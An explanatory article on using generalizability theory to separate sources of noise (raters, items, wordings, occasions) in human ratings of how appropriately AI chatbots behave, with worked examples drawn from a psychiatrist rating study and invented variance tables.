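# Measuring the noise in human ratings of how appropriately AI models behave, with generalizability theory

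## What is being measured, and why one agreement figure is not enough

An appropriateness rating is the score a person gives for how fitting, safe or acceptable an AI model's behaviour is in a given situation. Companies and researchers collect these ratings for behaviour that has no answer key, such as a chatbot's reply to someone in distress or its refusal of a doubtful request. They then rank the models by their average scores. But each score also depends on who gave it, which situation was chosen, when the rater scored it and how the rubric (the written question, definitions and scale labels) was worded. Generalizability theory, a statistical framework that psychologists built for tests and clinical ratings, splits the variation in scores among these sources. An evaluator can then see which sources could change the ranking and calculate how many raters and situations a stable comparison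 needs.

### Four chatbots and three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 90 invented messages from troubled users were given to each of four models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders, ADHD and other problems, and varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the symptoms. Each message is an item, and one model's answer to it is a response, so the study had 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written what, scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limitations. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together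 and practising on other examples.

Suppose one response gets a 2 for boundaries and the evaluator had expected a 4. The model may be bad at this in general, and seldom mention that it cannot diagnose anyone. Or the item may be hard. A message that hints at suicide without naming it gives any model less to go on, so all four may do badly. Or the model may usually do well but do badly on this particular item. Statisticians call this last effect an interaction, because it arises only from the combination of this model and this item.

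The score also depends on the rater. One of the three psychiatrists gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 responses, so a 2 from that person carries very little information about the model. A rater may also be harsh on only one model, perhaps because they dislike its style. The day may matter too. Each psychiatrist gave 2,880 scores, and someone who has just read several replies to suicidal users might judge the next one more strictly than they would on another day. The same rater might have given the same response a 4 instead of a 2 if the rubric had asked whether the chatbot kept to a proper role, rather than whether it stated its limits clearly. And if the researchers had sent the message again, the model might have written a different response.

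How to reduce noise in the ratings depends on where it comes from. Adding raters reduces the effect of one harsh psychiatrist, but it does nothing about an unlucky choice of messages. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* describes the converse case, in which adding items does not help because the problem is disagreement between raters.

### ICC and Krippendorff's alpha

Most studies of ratings report a single figure for how well the raters agree. One such figure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses being rated. It is near 1 when the responses differ and the raters score each one alike, and near 0 when scores depend little on which response is being rated. ICC(2,1) applies to a single rater's scores, and ICC(2,k) applies to the mean of k raters' scores, which is more reliable because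 individual quirks partly cancel. Jafari and colleagues obtained an overall ICC(2,1) of 0.269, and 0.525 for the mean of their three psychiatrists' ratings. By the convention they follow, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the raters disagreed with how much they would have disagreed if the same scores had been assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance. Researchers like it because it works with any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered categories such as a 5-point scale. The psychiatrists' overall alpha was 0.147, below the customary minimum of 0.67.

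Both figures are useful warnings. Neither tells an evaluator what to do next. Jafari and colleagues read their ICC as meaning that about 27% of the variation reflects true differences between responses, and that the other 73% is rater disagreement and measurement error. That 73% is a lump. Some of it may come from raters who are stricter across the board, which cannot reorder the models so long as everyone rates everything. Some may come from raters who rank the responses differently, which can. Some may be slips and moods. From 0.269 alone nobody could decide whether to hire more psychiatrists, retrain these three or rewrite the rubric. (The researchers did look further, at each rater's averages and in interviews, and concluded that the three held different clinical philosophies.)

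The 27% concerns differences between *responses*, and each response is one model's answer to one item. If some items were easy to answer well and others were hard, the responses would differ a great deal even if all four models were equally good. Someone who wants to rank the models needs the variation due to the models, which this ICC does not isolate.

Alpha can mislead in a similar way. It fell to −0.203 on boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues took to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. A constant gap in strictness between raters would also produce a negative alpha, and the gap here was large. The psychiatrist who gave nearly everything a 2 averaged 2.1, while a colleague averaged 3.8. The ICC for the same factor was slightly positive, at 0.087, which fits a gap in strictness better than it fits opposite rankings. Alpha does not separate the two,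 and the difference matters a lot when comparing models.

There is also more than one kind of ICC. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which used AI judges as raters, reports ICCs for empathy and helpfulness of 0.73 to 0.91 when only consistent ordering counted, but 0.29 to 0.74 when the scores had to match.

Clinicians can reach high agreement. Using the rubric of *VERA-MH* (2026), an automated safety evaluation for mental-health chatbots, practising clinicians who had calibrated beforehand reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on the same simulated conversations. But different conversations or a differently worded rubric might still have produced a different ranking of the chatbots. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the problem with simulated data in which AI raters score the appropriateness of 120 written requests by learners of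 English. When one AI rater scored the requests five times with the same prompt wording, alpha was typically .93. When Kishore also counted differences between AI raters and between wordings as error, the reliability of a single score was .74. These simulated figures don't show how large the drop would be with human raters, but for them too, an agreement figure covers only the conditions that the study varied.

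### From one error term to several

The habit of reporting one figure comes from classical test theory, the older approach to reliability in psychology and education. Classical theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single random error term, which includes everything that disturbs the score. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed an alternative in a 1963 paper subtitled "a liberalization of reliability theory". Their 1965 paper, *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended it to measurements with two sources of error at once.

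Their 1972 book with Harinder Nanda, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, brought the work together. Brennan and Liao (2020) write in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from that book, though its origins could be traced to the 1920s. The later book that people usually cite is Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001). Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat the theory as one of three prominent measurement theories, alongside classical test theory and item response theory.

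The new theory added a way to split the error term into parts, using analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing variation among its causes. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) retells a clinical example in which two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors accounted for 1.84 units of variation. Which survivors seemed more anxious depended partly on the rater, but this accounted for only 0.27 units. It depended much more on the interviewer, which accounted for 1.82, almost as much as the real differences between survivors. A further 1.58 remained unexplained. With only two interviewers these estimates are rough, but they clearly favor spending money on interviewers rather than raters. A study that checked only whether the two raters agreed would have missed the variation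 due to interviewers.

### The terms, applied to the chatbots

The *object of measurement* is the thing we want to score. In a ranking of chatbots, it is the model. In the ICC calculated from the psychiatrists' ratings, it was the individual response. Much published work on AI ratings has the same mismatch between what the statistic describes and what readers want to know.

A *facet* is any source of variation other than the object of measurement. In the chatbot case, the facets are raters, items, wordings and occasions. An occasion is one rating session, and on a second occasion the raters score the same responses again.

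Two facets, or a facet and the object of measurement, are *crossed* when every combination occurs. The three psychiatrists were crossed with the chatbots, because each of them rated all four. If each chatbot had had its own panel, the raters would have been *nested* within chatbots, and the evaluator could not have told whether low ratings came from a poor chatbot or a strict panel. Real designs are often neither fully crossed nor fully nested. *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* (Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues, 2020) describes British exam marking, where markers overlap in shifting pairs on different sets of candidates, and the standard calculations do not apply directly. An AI evaluation that gives each rater a different batch of responses can have the same problem.

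A facet is *random* when the levels in the study stand for many others, and *fixed* when the conclusion is meant only for the levels used. The 90 messages are naturally random, since they matter only as a sample of such messages. Raters are random if the psychiatrists stand for psychiatrists in general, but fixed if a clinic wants to know which chatbot its own three consultants prefer. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025) point out in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that practical guidance on the fixed case is scarce.

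Some facets are *hidden*, because the study holds them at one level. The psychiatrists used one rubric and scored each response once, and each model answered each message once. No analysis of these ratings can show how much the scores would change if the rubric were worded differently, the psychiatrists scored the same responses again, or the models answered the same messages again.

A *G study* (generalizability study) estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variation that belong to each source and to each combination of sources. For the chatbots, a thorough G study would have several psychiatrists rate every model's responses to every message, under two or more wordings, and repeat the ratings some weeks later. A *D study* (decision study) uses the estimated components to predict how reliable a planned evaluation would be. For example, six psychiatrists reading 40 messages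 per chatbot and two psychiatrists reading 120 both produce 240 ratings per chatbot on a given factor, and the D study predicts which plan would give the steadier ranking. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes the task with human raters as choosing how many raters, items and occasions to use with the resources available. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond classical metrics* that the G study and the D study are phases of one analysis.

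In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) discusses a case from Californian schools in which students did five practical science tasks and three raters scored every task. The raters were nearly interchangeable, but students' rank order changed a good deal from task to task. In the D study, adding raters barely helped. With a single rater, it took nine tasks to reach a generalizability coefficient (a reliability figure for rankings, from 0 to 1) of .80. Brennan remarks that investigators used to see high agreement between raters and assume there was no other serious reliability problem.

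### The universe of generalization

All of this assumes that the evaluator has decided which other ratings would have served equally well, a decision that cannot be made from the data. The 1972 book describes an observed score as "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". The evaluator would have accepted a score from a different psychiatrist, message or morning just as readily. The *universe of generalization* is the full set of raters, items, occasions and wordings to which a conclusion is meant to extend. An object's average over that set is its universe score, the counterpart of the true score in classical theory. The evaluator wants to know each chatbot's universe score, which the study estimates from a small sample of the set.

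Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, suggests that specifying this universe is perhaps the most important consideration in a D study, and insists that it is up to the investigator. In his example, two investigators study writing skills, one with college instructors with doctorates in mind as raters and the other with high school teachers. Neither is mistaken, though the results of one may be of little use to the other. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its outpatients might define the universe as messages like those its patients send, judged by clinicians of the kind it employs. A consumer group might want ordinary users as raters. A regulator worried about deaths might restrict the items to suicidal crises and accept any competent clinician as a rater. The four chatbots could rank in a different order under each definition, and with different reliability.

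The generalizability coefficient depends on whether the raters represent a larger group. In Kishore's simulated example, a design with four wordings and three AI raters has a coefficient of .93 if the three represent capable AI raters in general. If they are the only raters of interest, the same scores give a coefficient of .98. The higher figure is valid, but only for the narrower claim about what this particular panel judges. Researchers also need to decide which wordings belong to the same instrument. Kishore counts a paraphrase that keeps the rubric's meaning as another wording of one instrument, and a version that adds a criterion as a different instrument. Mixing the two would count a change in the question as noise.

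Disagreements of principle are the hardest to handle. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations, and argue that the differences in their scores reflect coherent views of good care, which averaging erases. If an evaluator treats raters as a random facet, those differences count as error around a common mean. This is reasonable if the question is how psychiatrists as a whole would rate a chatbot on average. If the question is whether a chatbot suits clinicians who prioritize safety or those who prioritize engagement, orientation should be a fixed facet in the analysis, with a separate score for each orientation. Generalizability theory can handle either, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

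## Splitting a rating into its sources

Generalizability theory treats each rating as a sum. The sum starts from an overall average and adds an amount for every source that moved the score up or down. When rater $r$ scores model $m$'s response to item $i$, with wording $w$ on occasion $o$, the equation for the rating $X$ is

$$X_{mirwo} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_r + \nu_w + \nu_o + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mr} + \nu_{mw} + \nu_{mo} + \nu_{ir} + e$$

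The grand mean, $\mu$, is the average over every model and over all the items, raters, wordings and occasions in the universe of generalization. Each $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu) is an effect, in points on the rating scale. An effect with one subscript is a main effect. For example, $\nu_r$ is rater $r$'s average minus the grand mean. An effect with two subscripts is an interaction. For example, $\nu_{mr}$ is the average score that rater $r$ gives model $m$, minus the grand mean, the model's effect and the rater's effect. The residual, $e$, is what remains of a rating after subtracting the grand mean and all the effects.

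Suppose a rater gives a 2 to a model that is better than average. Invented numbers can show how this might happen. The grand mean is 3.6, and this model usually scores 0.3 above it. The item is hard, which lowers every model's score by 0.7. The rater is strict (−0.5), the wording raises scores slightly (+0.1) and the session lowers them slightly (−0.1). This model does worse on this item than its general level and the item's difficulty would suggest (−0.6). The rater rather likes the model's style (+0.1) and is more lenient than usual on this item (+0.3). The remaining two interactions are zero and the residual is −0.5, so the total is 2.0.

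Nobody can observe these effects individually, but a G study can estimate how much each kind varies, using methods described in the next section. The variance component for raters, $\sigma^2_r$, is the variance of $\nu_r$ over all the raters in the universe. Brennan (2003) illustrates variance components with a thought experiment in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*. If every object of measurement had scores on every item, an investigator could average each object's scores, and the variance of those averages would be the variance component for objects of measurement. The theory assumes random sampling, which makes the effects uncorrelated, so the components add up to the total variance of single ratings.

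Five sources give 31 main effects and interactions. The equation above includes ten of them and leaves the other 21 in the residual, which can cause errors. Suppose a rater dislikes one model, but only under one wording. The dislike affects ratings on every item, so more items won't average it out, but treating it as residual means assuming that they will. Kishore keeps one such three-way term for AI raters. In the simulated data, its variance is 0.072, more than the 0.052 for the interaction between response and wording.

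### What each effect looks like in the data

The ratings form a set of spreadsheets, one per rater, each with a row for every item and a column for every model. Changing the wording or collecting ratings on a second occasion produces a new set.

A model effect is a column that runs high or low on all the sheets. A ranking is meant to capture this effect, but the effect also includes any taste that all the raters share. Kishore built such a taste into the simulation by making AI raters reward longer texts more than the human raters did. The variance counted as real differences between texts was then 1.089 for the AI raters and 0.871 for the humans, and part of the excess came from the AI raters' preference for length. Generalizability theory cannot detect this kind of bias, because consistent scores look the same whether or not the raters are rewarding the right thing.

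An item effect shows up as low scores across a whole row, as when every model responds poorly to a veiled hint at suicide. A rater effect shows up as low scores across a whole sheet. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one of the three psychiatrists gave empathy ratings that averaged 1.24 points lower than another's. Wording and occasion effects shift a whole set of sheets. Average scores under Kishore's four simulated wordings of one rubric ranged from 2.47 to 3.04, though the wordings differed only in details such as the order of the descriptors.

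Interactions are harder to spot. In a model × item interaction, one cell is out of line with its row and column on every rater's sheet. For example, a generally cautious model might go along with a user's delusion, and all the raters would notice. In a model × rater interaction, one column is out of line on only one sheet, so that rater would rank the models differently from the others. The psychiatrists' scores hint at this kind of interaction. On boundaries, the three raters' scores lay an average of 0.92 points from their central score for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4 (the mean absolute deviation). If the raters had differed in strictness by the same amount for every model, these figures would have been roughly equal, so some of the disagreement probably depended on which model had written the response.

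In a model × wording interaction, changing the rubric's wording raises or lowers a model's scores relative to the other models'. If the new version asks whether the chatbot stated its limits, a model that attaches a disclaimer to everything will gain. In a model × occasion interaction, the same kind of shift happens between sessions, perhaps because the raters have read a news story about one company's chatbot. In an item × rater interaction, one rater is unusually severe or lenient on a particular item, whichever model answered it. A psychiatrist who works with suicidal patients may mark every model's answer to a suicidal user more severely than colleagues do.

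The residual appears in individual ratings, each given by one rater to one response. It includes slips, moods and misreadings, as well as the rater's genuine reactions to that response. If each rater rates each response only once, no analysis can separate the genuine reactions from the rest.

### Relative error: what can reorder the models

An evaluator ranks models by their averages over $n_i$ items, $n_r$ raters, $n_w$ wordings and $n_o$ occasions. Take two models, A and B, in a fully crossed design. Both have met the same items, raters, wordings and occasions. The average item effect is therefore the same number in A's score as in B's, and so are the average rater, wording, occasion and item × rater effects. Subtracting one score from the other removes them all:

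$$\bar X_A - \bar X_B = (\nu_A - \nu_B) + (\bar\nu_{Ai} - \bar\nu_{Bi}) + (\bar\nu_{Ar} - \bar\nu_{Br}) + (\bar\nu_{Aw} - \bar\nu_{Bw}) + (\bar\nu_{Ao} - \bar\nu_{Bo}) + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B)$$

A bar stands for an average over the levels in the study. The first bracket is the real difference between the models, and everything after it is error. A psychiatrist who rates both models half a point low doesn't change the difference between their scores, but one who rates only model A half a point low does.

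The variance of an average of $n$ uncorrelated amounts is the variance of one of them divided by $n$. Applying this to each error term gives the relative error variance, written with a small delta:

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mr}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mw}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{n_o} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r n_w n_o}$$

This is the error variance of one model's position relative to the average of all models. The difference between two models has twice this error variance, because each model contributes its own error. Under Brennan's general rule for designs with random facets, like this one, relative error includes every variance component that involves the object of measurement and at least one facet.

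The error in a model's average rating depends on both the size of each variance component and the number of observations it is averaged over. If three raters each score 50 items, the residual averages out over 150 ratings per model. A rater's dislike of one model averages out over only three raters, because it affects all 50 of that rater's scores for the model. If only one wording is used, adding items or raters doesn't reduce any advantage that wording gives a model.

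The cancellation depends on raters being crossed with models. If raters are nested within models, the rater and item × rater components both enter relative error. Occasions can also be nested within models. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used the VERA-MH rubric to judge conversations from three chatbots, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They rated one chatbot's conversations at a time, and the researchers checked agreement and gave general feedback after each chatbot. This design was sensible for studying agreement but would be a weakness for ranking the chatbots, because if the clinicians had become stricter along the way, the chatbots they rated later would have looked worse.

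### Absolute error: what can move a model's score

Some decisions concern a model's score in itself. A hospital may require an average of at least 4 before it lets a chatbot near patients, or a company may compare this year's score with one that a different panel gave last year. Nothing cancels here, because there is no second model with the same raters and items to subtract. The error is now the distance between the model's observed average and its universe score, and the absolute error variance, written with a capital delta, puts the shared effects back:

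$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_o}{n_o} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ir}}{n_i n_r}$$

Each kind of error has a coefficient that compares it with the real variation between models. The generalizability coefficient, for rankings, is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2(\delta)}$$

and the dependability coefficient, for scores taken by themselves, is

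$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

Both coefficients run from 0 to 1. The dependability coefficient is never higher than the generalizability coefficient, because absolute error includes all of relative error. In Brennan's teaching example, a writing test with three essay topics and two raters has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.68.

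The literature does not use these terms consistently. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on reliability first uses "generalizability coefficient" for the model's share of all the variation, including item difficulty, and later for the ratio whose only error term is relative error. The two values can differ greatly when items vary a lot in difficulty, so it helps to check what the denominator includes.

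Whether to count raters' general leniency as noise matters more when raters differ more in leniency. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) analysed crowdworkers' scores for dialogues between users and recommendation chatbots. When the analysis counted each worker's leniency as noise, that noise largely hid the differences between dialogues. Modelling leniency separately revealed a consistent ordering of the dialogues on every dimension. The two analyses agreed on transparency because the workers hardly differed in leniency on that dimension.

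### An invented example

The variances in the table below are invented and are given in squared points on the rating scale. They are for a fully crossed evaluation with 50 items, three raters, one wording and one occasion, which gives 150 ratings per model.

| Source | Variance in single ratings | Divided by | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Item | 0.50 | 50 | – | 0.010 |
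| Rater | 0.30 | 3 | – | 0.100 |
| Wording | 0.05 | 1 | – | 0.050 |
| Occasion | 0.02 | 1 | – | 0.020 |
| Model × item | 0.40 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Model × rater | 0.03 | 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Model × wording | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Model × occasion | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Item × rater | 0.35 | 150 | – | 0.002 |
| Residual | 0.60 | 150 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| **Total error** | | | **0.047** | **0.229** |

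The generalizability coefficient is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.047), or 0.68. The dependability coefficient is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.229), or 0.30. The same 150 ratings therefore give a moderately good ranking and a poor estimate of any model's actual level. (How often a coefficient of 0.68 puts two models in the wrong order is a question for a later section.)

Taking square roots converts the variances to points on the rating scale. The models' universe scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32 points. The standard error is 0.22 points for a model's relative position and 0.48 points for its absolute score, so the typical error in an absolute score is larger than the typical difference between a model's universe score and the models' average.

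Models account for only 4% of the variance in single ratings, but most of the other 96% either cancels or averages out. The residual is the largest component in the table and contributes the least to relative error. The model × wording component is one thirtieth the size of the residual, yet it accounts for over 40% of the relative error because, with only one wording, it is not averaged down. The largest contribution to absolute error comes from the raters' general strictness, which does not affect the ranking.

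If each model had its own panel of three raters, with the same number of ratings, relative error would rise from 0.047 to 0.149 and the generalizability coefficient would drop from 0.68 to 0.40.

An evaluator who ran this study would not see all of this table, because with one wording and one occasion, a model's advantage under that wording can't be distinguished from general merit. Brennan (2022) deals with this mixing of effects when a facet has a single condition. In the example, the evaluator would attribute 0.125 to the models instead of the true 0.10 and would estimate the error at only 0.022, giving an apparent generalizability coefficient of 0.85. That coefficient would be fair for rankings under this wording on this occasion, but too high for the broader claim.

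Pass marks need one more adjustment. A dependability coefficient of 0.30 means that scores are a poor guide to how far each model lies from the average model. Deciding whether a model passes can be much easier if most models are nowhere near the mark. Brennan's 2003 paper gives a version of the coefficient for this case, with $\lambda$ as the pass mark:

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_m + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_m + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

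In the invented example, the coefficient is 0.83 if the grand mean lies one point above the pass mark. The ratings are no more precise than before, and a model close to the mark is still hard to classify. This illustrates why Brennan advises reporting error variances alongside the coefficients.

### Scoring responses and ranking models

So far the object of measurement has been the model, but studies of human ratings more often treat the individual response as the object. This choice changes whether several variance components count as true differences or as error.

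The intraclass correlation is a special case of the coefficients above, with raters as the only facet. The documentation of a Python library for AI evaluation, AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), spells out the match. ICC(2,k), which requires raters to give the same scores, equals the dependability coefficient. ICC(3,k), which requires only that they order things consistently, equals the generalizability coefficient. When the things being rated are responses, everything that makes one response differ from another counts as signal, including the difficulty of the item. If we leave aside the small wording and occasion interactions, the ICC for one rater's scores is

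$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{mi}}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{mi} + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{mr} + \sigma^2_{ir} + \sigma^2_e}$$

In the invented example this is 1.00 / 2.28, or 0.44. Of the 1.00 that is signal, 0.50 is item difficulty, which doesn't help rank models, and 0.40 is model × item interaction, which counts as error in a ranking. Only 0.10 comes from differences between models.

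Either kind of reliability can therefore change without the other. The following table shows the effect of three changes to the invented components, using the same design of 50 items, three raters, one wording and one occasion.

| Change to the example | ICC(2,1) for responses | Generalizability coefficient for models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Residual three times as large | 0.29 | 0.65 |
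| Model variance cut from 0.10 to 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Raters in perfect agreement | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Tripling the residual lowers the ICC well into the range that Jafari and colleagues call poor, but the ranking of the models becomes only slightly less reliable, because averaging over 150 ratings removes most of the extra noise. Making the models nearly equal barely changes the ICC, since the raters still agree about which responses are good, but it makes the ranking almost useless. Even if the raters agreed perfectly, the choice of items, the wording and the occasion would still introduce error into the ranking, and better rater training would not reduce it.

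In educational testing, individual scores are sometimes more reliable than group averages. *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores* (Brennan, 1993) analyzed a 60-question mathematics test taken by about 145 students in each school. The generalizability coefficient was 0.92 for students and 0.86 for school averages. Students differed widely within schools and the schools differed little, so even an average over 145 students depended noticeably on which students were enrolled. In ratings of AI behavior, models correspond roughly to schools, responses to students, and raters to test questions.

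Brennan also found a condition under which the group average is always less reliable than an individual's score, however many people are in each group. The condition is that groups account for a smaller share of the real differences between individuals than of the error in individuals' scores. Students' ratings of physics teachers at the University of Illinois barely met this condition. With 20 students per class and eight questions, the coefficient was 0.83 for an individual student's ratings but 0.65 for the class average, the score that mattered for judging the teacher. In an AI evaluation, the risk of an unreliable average would be greatest if the models were close in quality and the raters disagreed largely about which model they preferred.

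Most published ICCs for ratings of AI behaviour describe the reliability of scores for individual responses. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC(2,k) of 0.996 for nine people rating 300 responses, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. The researchers wanted a stable human standard for checking AI judges, and the ICC is the right figure for that purpose. It does not show whether the models would rank in the same order on a new set of prompts.

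In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three experts rated 267 replies to people seeking mental health support, and the researchers measured how well the experts agreed on which replies were adequate. One model wrote all 267 replies, so the agreement figure could not reflect differences between models.

In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians rated three chatbots with an agreement of 0.77, but this figure too describes single conversations. Whether 30 conversations per chatbot are enough to rank the three depends largely on how much each chatbot's safety varies across simulated users.

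The psychiatrists' averages over 90 messages may still separate the four models, despite the low ICC of 0.269. Whether they do depends largely on whether the psychiatrists preferred different models. Jafari and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so other researchers can estimate the model and model × rater variance components, though only roughly, because there are just four models and three raters.

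## Estimating the variance components

To estimate the components for the psychiatrists' ratings, or for any others, an analyst needs a table with one row per rating. Each row contains the score and identifiers for the model, item, rater, wording and occasion:

| Model | Item | Rater | Wording | Occasion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | R2 | W1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 17 | R2 | W1 | 1 | 2 |
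| A | 17 | R5 | W1 | 1 | 5 |
| A | 17 | R2 | W1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first and last rows, rater R2 scores the same response on two occasions. Each identifier has to refer to the same person or thing throughout. If two panels both number their raters 1 to 3, the software will treat six people as three. Averages over raters can't be used, because averaging removes variation that the G study estimates.

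### Analysis of variance

The oldest method is simple enough to do by hand. In this invented example, three raters each give four models one overall appropriateness score from 1 to 7.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Model D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The models' averages range from 2 to 5. Some of that spread would appear even if the models were equally good, because each average is based on only three noisy scores. Analysis of variance estimates how much of the spread is due to noise and subtracts it.

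We first calculate a mean square for each source. For models, we square the distance between each model's mean rating and the grand mean, add the squares and multiply by the number of raters: 3 × (1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 15. Dividing by the degrees of freedom (the number of independent differences, here 4 − 1 = 3) gives a mean square of 5. The same calculation for raters gives 8 / 2 = 4.

To find the residual, we predict each score by adding its row and column means and subtracting the grand mean. For rater 1 and model A, the prediction is 5 + 4.5 − 3.5 = 6, but the actual score is 7, which leaves a residual of 1. Six of the twelve scores differ from their predictions by one point, and the other six match. The sum of squares is therefore 6, the degrees of freedom are 3 × 2 = 6, and the mean square is 1.

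The second step uses the values that these mean squares would have on average over many samples of models and raters:

$$E(MS_m) = \sigma^2_e + n_r\sigma^2_m \qquad E(MS_r) = \sigma^2_e + n_m\sigma^2_r \qquad E(MS_e) = \sigma^2_e$$

We then put the observed mean squares in place of the expected ones and solve. The residual variance is 1, the model variance is (5 − 1) / 3 = 1.33 and the rater variance is (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the same solution for models and items and calls it the method of moments. The four models' average ratings have a variance of 1.67, of which 1.33 is model variance and the remaining fifth is noise. The generalizability coefficient for the mean of three raters is therefore 1.33 / 1.67, or 0.80.

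Adding items makes the bookkeeping longer. In a fully crossed study with one rating per combination of model, item and rater, the mean square for models contains the model × item and model × rater variances as well, and the solution is

$$\hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mi} - MS_{mr} + MS_e}{n_i n_r}$$

The residual mean square comes back in at the end because each of the two subtractions has already removed it once.

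### Mixed-effects equations

Most analysts now leave this work to software that fits a mixed-effects equation, which combines fixed quantities such as the grand mean with random effects such as those of raters. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula for models, items and raters under one wording and on one occasion is

```
score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | item) + (1 | rater)
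          + (1 | model:item) + (1 | model:rater) + (1 | item:rater)
```

The first `1` is the grand mean. The term `(1 | rater)` gives each rater a shift up or down and estimates the variance of those shifts, and `(1 | model:rater)` does the same for each pairing of a model with a rater. The residual needs no term in the formula. If the study has two or more wordings or occasions, the analyst adds terms for them and for their interactions with model.

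The software searches for the variances that make the observed ratings most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate them because it treats the estimated grand mean as if it were known exactly. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this, much as dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects a sample variance. When the table is complete and no estimate is negative, REML and analysis of variance give the same estimates, so the small table above again gives 1.33, 0.75 and 1. Kishore found that the two methods matched to three decimals on the simulated AI ratings, and that deleting 3% of those ratings at random changed no REML estimate by more than 0.001.

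An evaluator who cares only about the particular models in the study can make model a fixed effect by writing `score ~ model` in place of `1 + (1 | model)`. The equation then estimates the differences between those models directly. The model × item and model × rater terms should stay, because the items and raters are still samples.

### What Bayesian estimation adds

REML gives one best value for each component, while Bayesian estimation gives a probability distribution over possible values. The analyst first chooses a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone has seen the ratings. The software combines the prior with the ratings to form a new distribution, the posterior, and draws thousands of sets of values from it. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of variation among human annotators, drew 30,000 sets for an equation with random intercepts (overall shifts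 up or down) for items and annotators.

Each posterior draw includes a value for every variance component, so an analyst can compute a generalizability coefficient from each draw and see how much the coefficients vary. *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data* (Glas, Jorgensen and Ten Hove, 2025) describes this as one advantage of the method. Another is that prior knowledge makes variance components easier to estimate from small samples, which are common in studies with human observers. However, the method takes more computing time, and the analyst has to defend an extra assumption.

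### What a design can identify

No estimation method can separate two sources of variation that always change together. The table shows which components merge in some common designs.

| Design | What merges |
|---|---|
| Every rater scores every response once | Model × item × rater interaction with slips and other error |
| Each model has its own panel of raters | Raters' general strictness with model × rater interaction |
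| Each rater sees only one model's response to each item | Item × rater interaction with the residual |
| Nobody recorded who gave each score | All rater effects with the residual |
| One wording and one occasion | Model × wording and model × occasion interactions with the model component |

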